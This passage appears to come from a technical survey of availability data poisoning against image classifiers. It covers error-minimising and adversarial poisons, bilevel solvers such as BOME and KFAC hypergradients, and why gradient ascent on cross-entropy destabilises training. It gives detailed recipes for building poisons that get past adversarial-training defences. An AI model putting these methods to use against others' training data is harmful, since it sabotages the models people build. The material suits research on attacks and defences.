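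Their own method, stable error-minimising noise (SEM), still trains the network against worst-case perturbations but trains the noise against random ones. In steps 2 and 3 above, the poisoner draws each entry of μ at random between minus and plus the expected defence radius, instead of running PGD to find μ. SEM did more damage than either version of REM. Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect that worst-case perturbations are too similar to one another, so noise trained against them overfits and fails when the perturbation is different.

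To support this, they measured how well the source network and the noise each withstood adversarial perturbations at various stages of a REM run on CIFAR-10, and compared the results with the damage the poison did. The damage had a strong positive correlation with the network's robustness and a moderate negative correlation with the noise's robustness. These correlations are weaker evidence than the removal experiment, because any two quantities that rise or fall steadily during a run will correlate.

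A plausible explanation for the removal experiment's result is that the source network stands in for the network the defender will end up with. An adversarially trained network responds to different image patterns than an ordinary one does, so to plant a pattern that the defender's network will pick up, the poisoner needs a source network trained the same way.

The radius argument still applies to both methods. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes REM and SEM as effective only when the defence radius is less than half the poison radius. That limit is slightly too strict, because in the paper's own results both poisons still did great damage when the defence radius was exactly half the poison radius. They did little damage when it was three quarters.

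### Mixing the classes

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) challenged what researchers generally believed, that a poison could hardly hurt a defender whose radius was at least as large as the poisoner's. With both radii at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its method, EntF (short for "entangled features"), lowered the defender's accuracy by 13.31 points, about as much as discarding 83% of the training data.

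EntF works on features, the numbers that a network computes for an image just before the logits. In the code that Wen and colleagues released, the poisoner first trains a reference network with moderate adversarial training, at a radius of 4/255 in the published example. The poisoner then computes the centroid of each class, the average of its images' features, and finally looks for noise that changes each image's features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. EntF-push moves the features away from the centroid of the image's own class, and EntF-pull moves them towards the centroid of another class. In both cases the classes start to overlap.

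This is consistent with the bound of Tao and colleagues, which limits the clean loss by the adversarial loss on the poisoned data. The bound allows a high clean loss only when that adversarial loss is also high, and EntF makes the adversarial loss hard to lower by making the classes overlap. REM and SEM instead make it easy to lower, which harms the defender only if the radius is too small for the bound to apply.

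EntF has the opposite weakness to REM and SEM. Zhu and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on ordinary training and did only modest damage at small defence radii. Their own method, MI-UE, makes the features of images in the same class as similar as possible and keeps the classes apart, which is nearly the opposite of mixing them. Yet it did more damage than EntF when the poison and defence radii were both 8/255, and it also ruined models trained in the ordinary way. Overlapping classes are therefore not the only way to hurt a defender at equal radii, and the old belief is wrong as a general rule. Even so, the same poison does far less damage at equal radii than it does to an undefended model.

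### Attacking robustness instead of accuracy

A defender may use adversarial training to make the finished model withstand adversarial examples, not just to remove a poison. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, studied a poisoner who attacks this robustness. This poisoner's payoff in the game is the model's loss on the worst-case images within ε of the clean images, rather than its loss on the clean images themselves.

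A poison called a hypocritical perturbation strengthens features that are already in the data. In the small model with 30,000 weak features, a poisoner with a radius of 0.02 shifts every feature towards the correct label. For y = +1, the strong feature's average rises from 1 to 1.02, and each weak feature's average rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The defender's search, also with a radius of 0.02, subtracts 0.02 from each feature. This returns the averages to their clean-data values of 1 and 0.01, so adversarial training produces the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data.

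That classifier is right on 97.7% of clean examples, so a defender who checks only clean accuracy will see nothing wrong. But a perturbation of 0.02 at test time reverses all the weak features and cuts the classifier's accuracy to at most 15.9%. Adversarial training on unpoisoned data would have given a classifier with 83.6% accuracy under such perturbations.

For real images, Tao and colleagues first train a network on clean data, then use PGD to find the noise that most lowers the network's loss on each image. The poison was strongest when they trained this network adversarially, with a radius a quarter of the poison radius. Unlike the source network in REM, the network stays fixed while the poisoner computes the noise, so the poisoner needs only one search per image.

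The defender can respond with a larger radius. In the small model, 0.03 is enough because it reduces the weak features to zero. Tao and colleagues proved that a defence radius of 2ε suffices for any data and any poison within ε, provided the defender can make the adversarial loss low. The argument extends the one for clean accuracy. The first ε can undo the poison, and the second covers any perturbation of the clean image at test time. On image datasets, they found that 1.5ε to 1.75ε worked best, or 12/255 to 14/255 for a poison radius of 8/255.

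### Why these methods are stable

Error-minimising noise, REM, SEM and hypocritical perturbations are all made by minimising the loss on the poisoned images. Cross-entropy cannot go below zero, so none of these minimisations can diverge. The maximisation inside REM and SEM is also safe because it is the same bounded PGD search used in adversarial training. EntF doesn't lower the training loss, but it also avoids maximising the clean loss because it uses distances between features in a fixed network.

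The trade-off for this stability is that the methods do not solve the game between poisoner and defender. Liu, Xu and colleagues write down the full problem but approximate it because it is too complex to solve directly. In REM, the noise and the source network both lower the same loss, which makes the game cooperative, and no term measures the network's performance on clean images.

A low training loss is not harmful in itself. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for long enough also reaches a training loss near zero, and it does well on the test images. The poisoner's objective does not require the network to rely on the noise, so a poison that scores better on that objective may do less harm.

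A practical reason to accept such a substitute is that it takes much less time to compute. Tao and colleagues (2021) timed an earlier attack, L2C, which tackles the two-level problem by training a separate network to produce the noise. It took 7,412 minutes on CIFAR-10, more than five days. Their own five poisons took between 6 seconds and 39 minutes, and most did about as much damage as L2C.

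## Computing the equilibrium with gradients

### Why plain gradient ascent fails

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to alternate gradient steps, with the defender lowering the training loss and the poisoner then trying to raise the loss on clean images. Let h(w, θ) be the training loss on the poisoned images, where w is the poison and θ the model's weights, and let l(θ) be minus the average attack loss on the clean images. Since w does not appear in l, the gradient of l with respect to w is zero when the weights are fixed, and the poison never changes. Lu and colleagues note that ordinary gradient descent ascent fails for this reason.

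The poison affects the clean loss only through training. Let θ*(w) be the weights that training on poison w produces. By the chain rule,

dl/dw = (dθ*/dw)ᵀ · ∇_θ l(θ*)

The factor ∇_θ l takes one ordinary gradient computation. The other factor, dθ*/dw, describes how each trained weight would shift if the poison changed slightly. It follows from the fact that the training loss has zero slope at its minimum, so ∇_θ h(w, θ*(w)) = 0 for every w. Differentiating this equation with respect to w gives

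∇²_θw h + H · dθ*/dw = 0

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for dθ*/dw gives the total derivative:

dl/dw = −(∇²_θw h)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇_θ l

An example with a single weight θ shows the effect of the inverse Hessian. If the training loss is h = 2θ² − wθ, the Hessian is 4 and the best θ is w/4, so it moves by 0.25 for each unit of w. If h = 0.05θ² − wθ, the Hessian is 0.1 and the best θ moves by 10 for each unit of w. A poison therefore moves the weights most in directions where the training loss is nearly flat.

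A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 10^14 entries, far too many to store. The formula also requires H to be invertible, and H is not invertible if the training loss is completely flat in some direction, as is common in neural networks. Any practical method has to approximate the total derivative or avoid it.

### Unrolling

Unrolling replaces θ*(w) with the weights after T ordinary training steps. Each step is a formula, so software can differentiate through the whole sequence. With step size α, and with S_t for the derivative of the weights after t steps with respect to the poison,

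S_(t+1) = (I − αH_t) · S_t − α · ∇²_θw h

where I is the identity matrix and S_0 is zero. The last term is the poison's direct effect on the current step, and the other term carries forward its effect on earlier steps.

Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, relate unrolling to the exact formula. Unrolling a single step replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix scaled by the step size, and so ignores curvature. Unrolling infinitely many steps from the optimum, with a small enough step size, gives the exact inverse.

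Short unrolling is least accurate when the poison affects the trained weights most. In the two single-weight examples, ten unrolled steps with a step size of 0.1 give a derivative of 0.2485 when the Hessian is 4, close to the true 0.25. When the Hessian is 0.1, they give 0.96, less than a tenth of the true value.

Longer unrolling takes more memory and time. Lu and colleagues tested Back-gradient, an unrolling attack, on a small convolutional network for MNIST, with poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set. It ran for 2,153 hours, partly because it creates the poisoned images one at a time, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. MetaPoison, designed for targeted poisoning, unrolls only two steps but averages over 24 networks. Against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it took 108 hours and lowered accuracy by 2.05 points.

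More recent work has made long unrolling practical. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses an algorithm called REPLAY to compute the gradient through an entire training run. In its poisoning experiment, poisoned images replace part of the training set. Every round trains a new network from random weights, then moves these images in the direction that raises the loss on validation images. This attack outperformed the best earlier one by an order of magnitude.

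### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu and colleagues use the exact formula without building the Hessian H. They need only the vector v = H⁻¹ · ∇_θ l, which solves H · v = ∇_θ l. The conjugate gradient method finds v by repeatedly improving a guess. Each improvement requires the product of H with a single vector, which software can compute with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

In each round of the resulting algorithm, total gradient descent ascent, the poisoner takes one step along the total derivative and the defender then takes 20 training steps. Against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack took 162 hours on eight GPUs. With 3% poison, it lowered accuracy by 5.54 points, more than twice as much as MetaPoison. Giving the poisoner 20 steps for every defender step lowered the accuracy of a three-layer network on MNIST slightly more (by 1.71 points instead of 1.50), but took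 ten times as much computation.

Lu and colleagues used a zero-sum attack to alter every training image, which took only 1.8 hours for ResNet-18. In this version, the poison appears directly in the loss that the poisoner maximises, so an ordinary gradient is enough.

### Replacing the defender's problem with a gap

The GUE attack of Liu and colleagues keeps the non-zero-sum game but needs no second derivatives. It relies on BOME, a general method for bilevel problems from *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022). BOME first restates the condition that θ is a best response. Define the gap

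q(w, θ) = h(w, θ) − min over θ' of h(w, θ')

The gap q(w, θ) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when θ minimises the training loss. The poisoner then minimises l(θ) over both w and θ, subject to q(w, θ) ≤ 0. The algorithm can now update the weights θ directly, as long as they end up at a minimum of the training loss.

Nobody knows the true minimum for a neural network. BOME therefore takes T further descent steps from the current weights, ten by default, and calls the result θ_T. The estimated gap is

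q̂(w, θ) = h(w, θ) − h(w, θ_T)

Its gradient has one part for the weights and one for the poison:

∇_θ q̂ = ∇_θ h(w, θ)

∇_w q̂ = ∇_w h(w, θ) − ∇_w h(w, θ_T)

The calculation treats θ_T as a constant, although a different poison would have led the ten steps to a different θ_T. If θ_T were an exact minimum, this would introduce no error, because a tiny shift in θ_T would not change the training loss. After only ten steps, the loss usually still has some slope, so the gradient is approximate, but computing it requires neither the inverse Hessian nor unrolling.

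The method can produce a harmful poison through the poison part of the gradient. Suppose the current weights do badly on clean images, but further training would move away from them. Reducing the gap through w means finding noise for which the current weights fit the poisoned images almost as well as the further-trained weights do. The defender's training is then less likely to leave the current weights.

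### The dynamic barrier step

Each step has to lower l and shrink the gap, and these aims often conflict. The algorithm moves the weights and the poison together by −β · δ, where β is the step size. It chooses the direction δ as close as possible to ∇l, the attack gradient, subject to

⟨∇q̂, δ⟩ ≥ ρ · ‖∇q̂‖²

The left side is the inner product of the two vectors, and ρ is a positive constant. For a small enough step, the condition ensures that the gap falls by at least about β · ρ · ‖∇q̂‖². The closest direction that satisfies it is

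δ = ∇l + λ · ∇q̂, with λ = max( 0, ρ − ⟨∇l, ∇q̂⟩ / ‖∇q̂‖² )

The multiplier λ is zero if a step along ∇l would already shrink the gap fast enough. Otherwise, λ is just large enough for the added gap gradient to meet the condition. The method is called dynamic barrier gradient descent. *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2026) explains that "barrier" refers to this lower bound, which changes at each step, and that the method does not use an explicit barrier function. Ye and colleagues set the constant to 0.5 by default. Liu and colleagues use 1.5, which puts more weight on closing the gap.

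### The poison generator

Liu and colleagues train a second network, the generator, that takes an image and produces the noise for it, instead of optimising the 153.6 million colour changes for CIFAR-10 one by one. From here on, w stands for the generator's weights. The generator is a U-Net, which compresses an image into a small representation and expands it back to full size, with extra connections that carry fine detail across. Lu and colleagues also use a generator, but theirs takes the label as well as the image.

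The generator's last layer applies the function ε · tanh, which turns any number into one between −ε and ε, so the result needs no projection back to the limit. With ε at 8/255, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a change of about 3.7 units on the scale from 0 to 255, and a raw output of 3 becomes about 7.96. However, tanh is almost flat for large raw outputs. At 3 its slope is about 0.01, so a colour change already close to the limit responds very little to further training.

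For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following.

1. Run the generator on the clean images and add the noise it produces.
2. Copy the classifier and train the copy for ten steps on the noisy images, which gives θ_T.
3. Compute the gap gradient from the training losses of the classifier and its copy.
4. Compute the attack gradient on the clean images, and from both gradients compute λ.
5. Update the classifier and the generator:

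θ ← θ − β · (∇l + λ · ∇_θ q̂)

w ← w − β · λ · ∇_w q̂

Liu and colleagues run this for 50 passes through the data, with a step size of 0.01 for the classifier and 0.1 for the generator. Each batch takes about 13 gradient computations, ten of them for the copy. GUE-AT, the version for a defender who uses adversarial training, replaces h with the TRADES loss and runs for 150 passes. Every gradient of the training loss requires a ten-step PGD search first, which raises the count to about 130 per batch.

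### One step in three variables

We can follow a step by hand using a classifier with two weights and a generator with one parameter. Suppose the gap gradient is (0.8, 0, 0.6), with the generator's entry last. The 0.6 could be the difference between two rates: raising the generator parameter increases the training loss at a rate of 0.9 for the current weights and 0.3 for the further-trained copy. Let the attack gradient be (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Its last entry is always zero because the generator does not appear in the clean loss.

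The squared length of the gap gradient is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the inner product of the two gradients is −0.48. With ρ = 1.5, the multiplier is λ = 1.5 + 0.48 = 1.98.

| | First weight | Second weight | Generator parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack gradient | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.98 × gap gradient | 1.584 | 0 | 1.188 |
| Update direction δ | 0.984 | 0.8 | 1.188 |

The inner product of δ with the gap gradient is 0.787 + 0.713 = 1.5, exactly the required minimum.

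With a step size of 0.1 for all three variables, a step along the attack gradient alone would raise the clean loss by about 0.1 but also widen the gap by about 0.048. The combined step narrows the gap by about 0.15 and raises the clean loss by only about 0.005. It also decreases the first weight, which the attack gradient alone would have increased.

The generator parameter falls by 0.1 × 1.98 × 0.6, or about 0.119. Only the term λ times the gap gradient moves it, so the attack gradient can change the step only by changing λ. If the attack gradient were (2, 0.8, 0), the inner product would be 1.6, so λ would be zero and the generator would not move. A very large attack gradient that opposes the gap gradient makes both λ and the step very large.

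A very small gap gradient also makes λ large. If it shrinks to (0.08, 0, 0.06) in the example, λ rises to 6.3. The product λ · ∇q̂ stays moderate, but λ also multiplies any error in the gap gradient, and gradients from small batches always contain some error. *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2026) identifies an unstable region where the lower-level gradient is small and opposes the upper-level gradient. It proposes a modified step whose multiplier stays bounded, though for a simpler class of problems with no separate variable for the leader.

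### What the convergence proof assumes

Ye and colleagues prove that BOME converges under three assumptions, stated here for the poisoning game.

- For every poison, the training loss has a single minimum and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ‖∇_θ h‖² ≥ κ · q for some κ > 0. The loss can then be flat only at its lowest point.
- The gradients of l and h are Lipschitz continuous, so they never change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in w and θ.
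- The values of l and h and the lengths of their gradients all stay below a fixed number M, whatever w and θ are.

A second theorem weakens the first assumption by allowing many local minima, provided the inequality holds in the region around each one. It then guarantees only that the weights approach a local minimum.

Using cross-entropy as the attack loss violates the boundedness assumption when the weights are unconstrained, because l can fall without limit. The theorem then gives no guarantee, so Liu and colleagues replace the attack loss with a surrogate that has an upper limit. The training loss is also cross-entropy and therefore unbounded, but this is less of a problem because the algorithm minimizes it.

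Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is modest. Ye and colleagues measure progress by

min over λ ≥ 0 of ‖∇l + λ · ∇q‖² + q

This quantity is close to zero when the weights are nearly a best response and no small step can lower l without widening the gap. With a suitable step size, the best value found in N iterations shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), apart from an error that falls quickly as T grows. Halving this value can therefore take 16 times as many iterations. The algorithm may approach a point that is only locally optimal, which need not be a good poison. The proof assumes exact gradients and plain gradient descent for the inner steps, whereas Liu and colleagues use small batches and the Adam optimiser.

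The assumptions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Ye and colleagues tested BOME on a game in which the leader picks a number v to minimise vθ and the follower picks θ to maximise it. The solution is v = θ = 0. If both players take ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1, they spiral outwards, and their squared distance from the solution grows by 1% per step. BOME reached the solution, even though vθ is unbounded above and below. A game with two variables is weak evidence about networks with millions of weights, but it shows that the method can converge when the loss is unbounded.

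### The most favourable response instead of the least favourable

The algorithm minimises l over w and θ together, which solves the optimistic version of the game. Liu and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists for the pessimistic version, so the algorithm's solution may not be that equilibrium.

The difference can be large. A big enough network can classify every noisy training image correctly and every clean one incorrectly by treating the noise as a signal. Such a network exists even if the noise is random and different for each image, so random noise would count as an excellent poison under the favourable version of the problem. Yet Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on images with random noise still learned well. Ordinary training has no term that rewards mistakes on clean images, so it has no particular tendency to find the network the poisoner wants.

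The algorithm searches only some networks, and in practice it may never reach such an extreme solution. But the clean loss of the classifier inside the algorithm is an unreliable measure of the poison's strength, because the attack gradient has been pushing that classifier towards mistakes. The proper test is to train a new network on the finished poison without the attack gradient, as Liu and colleagues do in their evaluations.

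### Approximating the Hessian

Liao and colleagues return to the total derivative and use KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) to reduce the computation needed for the inverse Hessian. KFAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its curvature with two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the exact block of the Hessian has about 69 billion entries, while the two matrices together have about 524,000. Inverting each matrix separately gives the inverse of the approximation for the whole layer.

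They first repeated Lu and colleagues' setting, with poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points, with computing time in brackets.

| Model and data | Total gradient, conjugate gradients | Total gradient, KFAC | BOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) |
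| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) |

KFAC did more damage than conjugate gradients in less time, even though conjugate gradients would give the exact answer if they ran long enough. This is probably because they stop after a few iterations, which is too early when the loss curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Liao and colleagues measured this effect in a linear regression with 100 examples. With 100 weights, the inverse Hessian from ten iterations of conjugate gradients had an error of about 0.09%. With 500 weights the error was 7.8%, while KFAC's was 0.76% in both cases. This test favors KFAC, because KFAC has no structural error for a linear model with squared loss.

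They also tried availability poisoning in Liu and colleagues' framework, with a U-Net generator and the bounded surrogate loss. They computed the poisons against a small convolutional network and then trained new networks on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test images.

| Method | ResNet-18 | Small convolutional network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 92.36 | 86.89 | – |
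| Conjugate gradients | 78.23 | 57.32 | 11.5 h |
| BOME | 48.09 | 26.34 | 2.2 h |
| KFAC | 42.33 | 22.96 | 3.8 h |
| Error-minimising noise | 32.71 | 21.83 | under 0.5 h |

Liao and colleagues used a poison radius of 25/255 in this experiment, about three times the usual 8/255, because most of the bilevel methods failed to produce effective poisons below that level. Liu and colleagues reported much stronger poisons from BOME at 8/255. They computed the poisons against a ResNet-18 instead of a small network, which may explain part of the difference, but such varied results suggest that BOME depends heavily on its settings.

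Error-minimising noise, which is generated without trying to solve the game, was the fastest method and the most damaging. Better gradients narrowed the gap but did not close it, and Liao and colleagues conclude that optimising the noise directly may still be preferable in some large attacks of this kind.

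## Why maximising cross-entropy makes gradients grow without limit

### Two derivatives of the same loss

The derivative of cross-entropy, −ln p_y, with respect to p_y is −1/p_y, which is −10 when p_y is 0.1 and −1,000,000 when p_y is 0.000001. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model. A common method is to raise the model's cross-entropy on those examples by gradient ascent. The paper attributes this method's exploding gradients and instability to the derivative with respect to p_y.

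This explanation skips a step. An algorithm adjusts the weights, which determine the logits, and softmax then turns the logits into p_y. Softmax is very flat where p_y is small, because p_y changes with its own logit at the rate p_y(1 − p_y). By the chain rule,

dL_ce/dz_y = (−1/p_y) · p_y(1 − p_y) = −(1 − p_y)

The factor 1/p_y cancels. For a wrong class k, the derivative is simply p_k. For all the logits together,

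∇_z L_ce = p − e_y

where p is the list of probabilities and e_y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, and the third class correct, the gradient is (0.67, 0.24, −0.91).

The length of this gradient has a fixed limit. The entries for the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so their squares add up to at most (1 − p_y)². The entry for the correct class contributes another (1 − p_y)². Therefore

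‖p − e_y‖ ≤ √2 · (1 − p_y) ≤ √2

| p_y | Loss | Derivative with respect to p_y | Derivative with respect to the correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | −10 | −0.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | −1,000 | −0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | −1,000,000 | −0.999999 |

Standard software computes the loss directly from the logits and uses p − e_y as its gradient, so the huge numbers in the third column never enter the calculation.

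### A push that does not fade

Ordinary training moves up this table, so as p_y approaches 1, the logit gradient shrinks towards zero and training slows down by itself. Maximising the loss moves down the table, where the gradient approaches its full size and stays there. With ten classes, the gradient's length is at least 1.05 · (1 − p_y), so once p_y falls below 0.001, the length is between about 1.05 and 1.41, however small p_y becomes.

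Maximising cross-entropy also pushes hardest on images the model already misclassifies. The correct logit of an image with p_y = 0.000001 receives about 100 times as strong a push as that of an image with p_y = 0.99, which the model still gets right. A poisoner who maximises average cross-entropy therefore puts most of the effort into images that don't need it.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, state the same property for language models, where the classes are the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). As the probability of the correct token goes to zero, the gradient with respect to its logit approaches a magnitude of 1. They conclude that the gradient with respect to the weights is at most √2 · ‖∂z/∂θ‖, where ∂z/∂θ is how the logits change with the weights, but does not fade as the token becomes less likely. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out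 that ascent can keep raising the loss by lowering the correct logit or by raising the others, neither of which has a natural end.

Gradient ascent does not converge because the loss is convex in the last layer's weights. If the earlier layers are fixed, the logits are linear in these weights, so the average cross-entropy is a convex function of them. The gradient of a convex function is zero only at a global minimum, so even a local maximum would have to be a global minimum. If the gradient with respect to the last layer is zero, the loss is therefore as low as that layer can make it, while the poisoner wants it to be high.

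### How depth turns a steady push into an explosion

The gradient with respect to the weights is a product:

∇_θ L_ce = (∂z/∂θ)ᵀ · (p − e_y)

The norm of p − e_y is at most √2, so the gradient can only explode if ∂z/∂θ does. In a deep network this factor depends on the weights, because a change in one layer passes through all the later layers before it reaches the logits.

A toy model shows the effect. Let the logit of a wrong class be the product of L weights, as in a chain of L layers with one unit each, an input of 1 and no activation functions. Suppose the push on this logit has a constant strength of 1. The derivative of the product with respect to one weight is the product of the other L − 1 weights. If all the weights start at the same value a, they remain equal, and each grows at the rate

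da/dt = a^(L−1)

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, which is very small. If a starts at 1, the solution is a = 1 + t for one layer, a = e^t for two layers and a = 1/(1 − t) for three. With three layers, the weights become infinite at t = 1. The table gives the size of each weight, with the gradient on it in brackets.

| t | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
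| 0 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 0.5 | 1.5 (1) | 1.65 (1.65) | 2 (4) |
| 0.9 | 1.9 (1) | 2.46 (2.46) | 10 (100) |
| 0.99 | 1.99 (1) | 2.69 (2.69) | 100 (10,000) |

The explosion happens sooner in networks with more layers. For L > 2, it happens at t = 1/(L − 2), which is 0.5 for four layers and 0.125 for ten.

An unbounded loss does not by itself make gradients explode. With one layer, the weight grows without limit but the gradient stays at 1. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe this case for a linear softmax classifier in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Once the classifier gives the correct class almost no probability, each ascent step changes that class's weights by about the step size times the input, so the weights diverge in proportion to the number of steps. They attribute what they call catastrophic collapse in language models to updates that likewise fail to slow down. When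 they used gradient ascent to make a model forget part of its training data, its general performance soon fell to zero and it began to produce gibberish.

A computer takes finite steps, so the three-layer weights do not become infinite at t = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the run looks normal until a few steps near the end ruin it. The weights reach about 6 after ten steps, 58 after 13, 16,000 after 15 and 26 million after 16.

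Treating the push as constant is also a simplification, but it has little effect. If there are two classes and the correct logit stays at zero, the true push is 1 − p_y, which starts at 0.73 and quickly approaches 1. This delays the explosion only from t = 1 to about t = 1.06. If the same three-weight product is instead the logit of the correct class and training lowers the loss, the push starts at 0.27 and shrinks. Each weight then reaches only about 1.24 at t = 1.

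Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, does not reliably prevent the explosion. If it subtracts c · a from the growth rate, the one-layer weight settles at 1/c. With two layers, the growth rate becomes (1 − c) · a, so the weights still grow exponentially if c is below 1. With three layers, the rate is a² − c · a, so the weights grow whenever a exceeds c. Weights that start at 1 already meet this condition for any usual value of c.

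### The general result for homogeneous networks

*Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies homogeneous networks, a much wider class of models that behave this way. A network is L-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. A plain ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms is an example. If the weights keep their direction and only their overall size r changes, a constant push makes r grow at a rate proportional to r^(L−1), as in the toy model.

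Kumar and Haupt's *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) studies the start of ordinary training, when very small weights keep the outputs near zero. The error on each example then hardly changes, so the push on the outputs is nearly constant. Kumar and Haupt find that, under a constant push, the weights can become infinite in finite time if L is greater than 2, and prove that they remain finite at every finite time if L = 2. In ordinary training the nearly constant push lasts only briefly, because the error shrinks as the network begins to fit the data. Maximising cross-entropy over the weights instead makes the push stronger, and it stays strong.

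The weights explode only from some starting points. If the three weights in the toy model all start at −1, their product is −1, and under a constant upward push each weight follows a = −1/(1 + t). The gradient shrinks as the weights approach zero, so they get stuck there. In a network with millions of weights, however, the loss can usually grow in some direction, and small random differences between batches help gradient ascent move in that direction.

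### Batch normalisation

The toy model exaggerates what happens in a ResNet-18, the network against which Liu and colleagues compute their poisons, because a ResNet applies batch normalisation after each convolution. For a value h computed by the convolution, the operation is

BN(h) = γ · (h − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over the current batch, and γ and β are trained numbers. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) explains that this makes the loss independent of the scale of the weights just before the normalisation. Doubling those weights doubles h, μ and σ together, and the result stays the same.

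Larger convolution weights therefore do not raise the logits, and they receive smaller gradients. *Norm matters* (2018) shows that the gradient on such weights is proportional to 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is their length. The gradient is also at right angles to w, since moving along w does not change the loss, so by Pythagoras' theorem each step makes w a little longer. If the signal from the later layers had a constant size, ‖w‖ would eventually grow only with the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling it would take about 16 times as many steps. The direction of w would also change more and more slowly. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) gives the effective learning rate as the ordinary rate divided by ‖w‖².

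But the output layer usually has no normalisation after it, so its weights still set the scale of the logits, as *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) notes. The trained parameters γ and β in the last few normalisation layers also affect the logits' scale, because they set the scale of the features that the output layer receives.

Doubling the output weights together with these last γ and β multiplies the logits by about four, ignoring the output layer's bias. By this rough count, a ResNet-18 behaves like the toy model with two layers, and its weights should grow exponentially, which is slower than becoming infinite in finite time but still has no limit. Normalisation only partly protects the convolutions, because their gradients pass back through the output weights and it divides them only by the size of the convolutions' own weights.

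### A theorem from machine unlearning

In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about gradient ascent on cross-entropy. It applies to plain feed-forward networks whose activation functions have a bounded slope, such as ReLU or tanh, and it doesn't assume equal weights or a constant push.

They begin with a lemma: if the loss goes to infinity, so does the length of the logit vector. Let m be the margin (the largest wrong logit minus the correct one). With K classes,

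m ≤ L_ce ≤ ln(1 + K · e^m)

For ten classes and m = 20, for example, the loss lies between 20 and about 22.3. The loss can therefore grow without limit only if m does, which requires the logits to move further apart. A gap of m requires a logit vector of length at least m/√2.

The theorem next uses the last layer, where the logits are z = W · a. Here W is the matrix of the layer's weights and a is the list of features it receives, so ‖z‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖a‖. There are two cases.

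- If the features stay below some fixed length, the last layer's weights must go to infinity. When the features are never longer than 10, for instance, a logit vector of length 1,000 needs a weight matrix of size at least 100.
- If the features have no such limit, the last layer's gradient becomes arbitrarily large at some steps. This gradient has length ‖p − e_y‖ · ‖a‖, and the first factor does not fade.

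In the first case, the last layer's gradient stays bounded because both of its factors are bounded. Any explosion must appear in the earlier layers, which receive the signal Wᵀ(p − e_y). Garg and colleagues prove that the gradients of these layers go to infinity if the features are bounded, the signal keeps a fixed share of its length in the direction that W amplifies most, and the layers in between do not cancel any signal.

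This last condition fails if even one ReLU unit in the layer just before the output is switched off for an image, because that unit then blocks the signal completely. Even for smoother activation functions, the proof needs a fixed lower limit on how much signal gets through, whereas the theorem only requires the amount to be above zero at each step. The result is therefore much better supported for the last layer than for the earlier layers.

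All these statements are also conditional on the loss going to infinity. They do not prove that gradient ascent always takes it there.

### Experiments with ascent and descent together

The theorems concern pure ascent, but the solver of Liu and colleagues raises the classifier's loss on clean images and, whenever λ is above zero, also lowers it on poisoned ones. The gradient difference method in unlearning closely resembles this solver. It raises the loss on the data to be forgotten and lowers it on the data to be kept. Experiments with that method are therefore better evidence about the solver than experiments with ascent alone.

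Garg and colleagues tested cross-entropy maximisation on Phi-1.5, a language model with about 1.3 billion weights. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices called adapters. Within 1,000 iterations, the gradients reached a length of about 100,000, even though the method was also lowering the loss on the retained data. When they passed each adapter through a bounded function, the length stayed between about 10 and 100, which supports the idea that growing weights make the gradients grow. Each adapter is a product of two trained matrices, so even a single adapted layer resembles the two-layer toy model.

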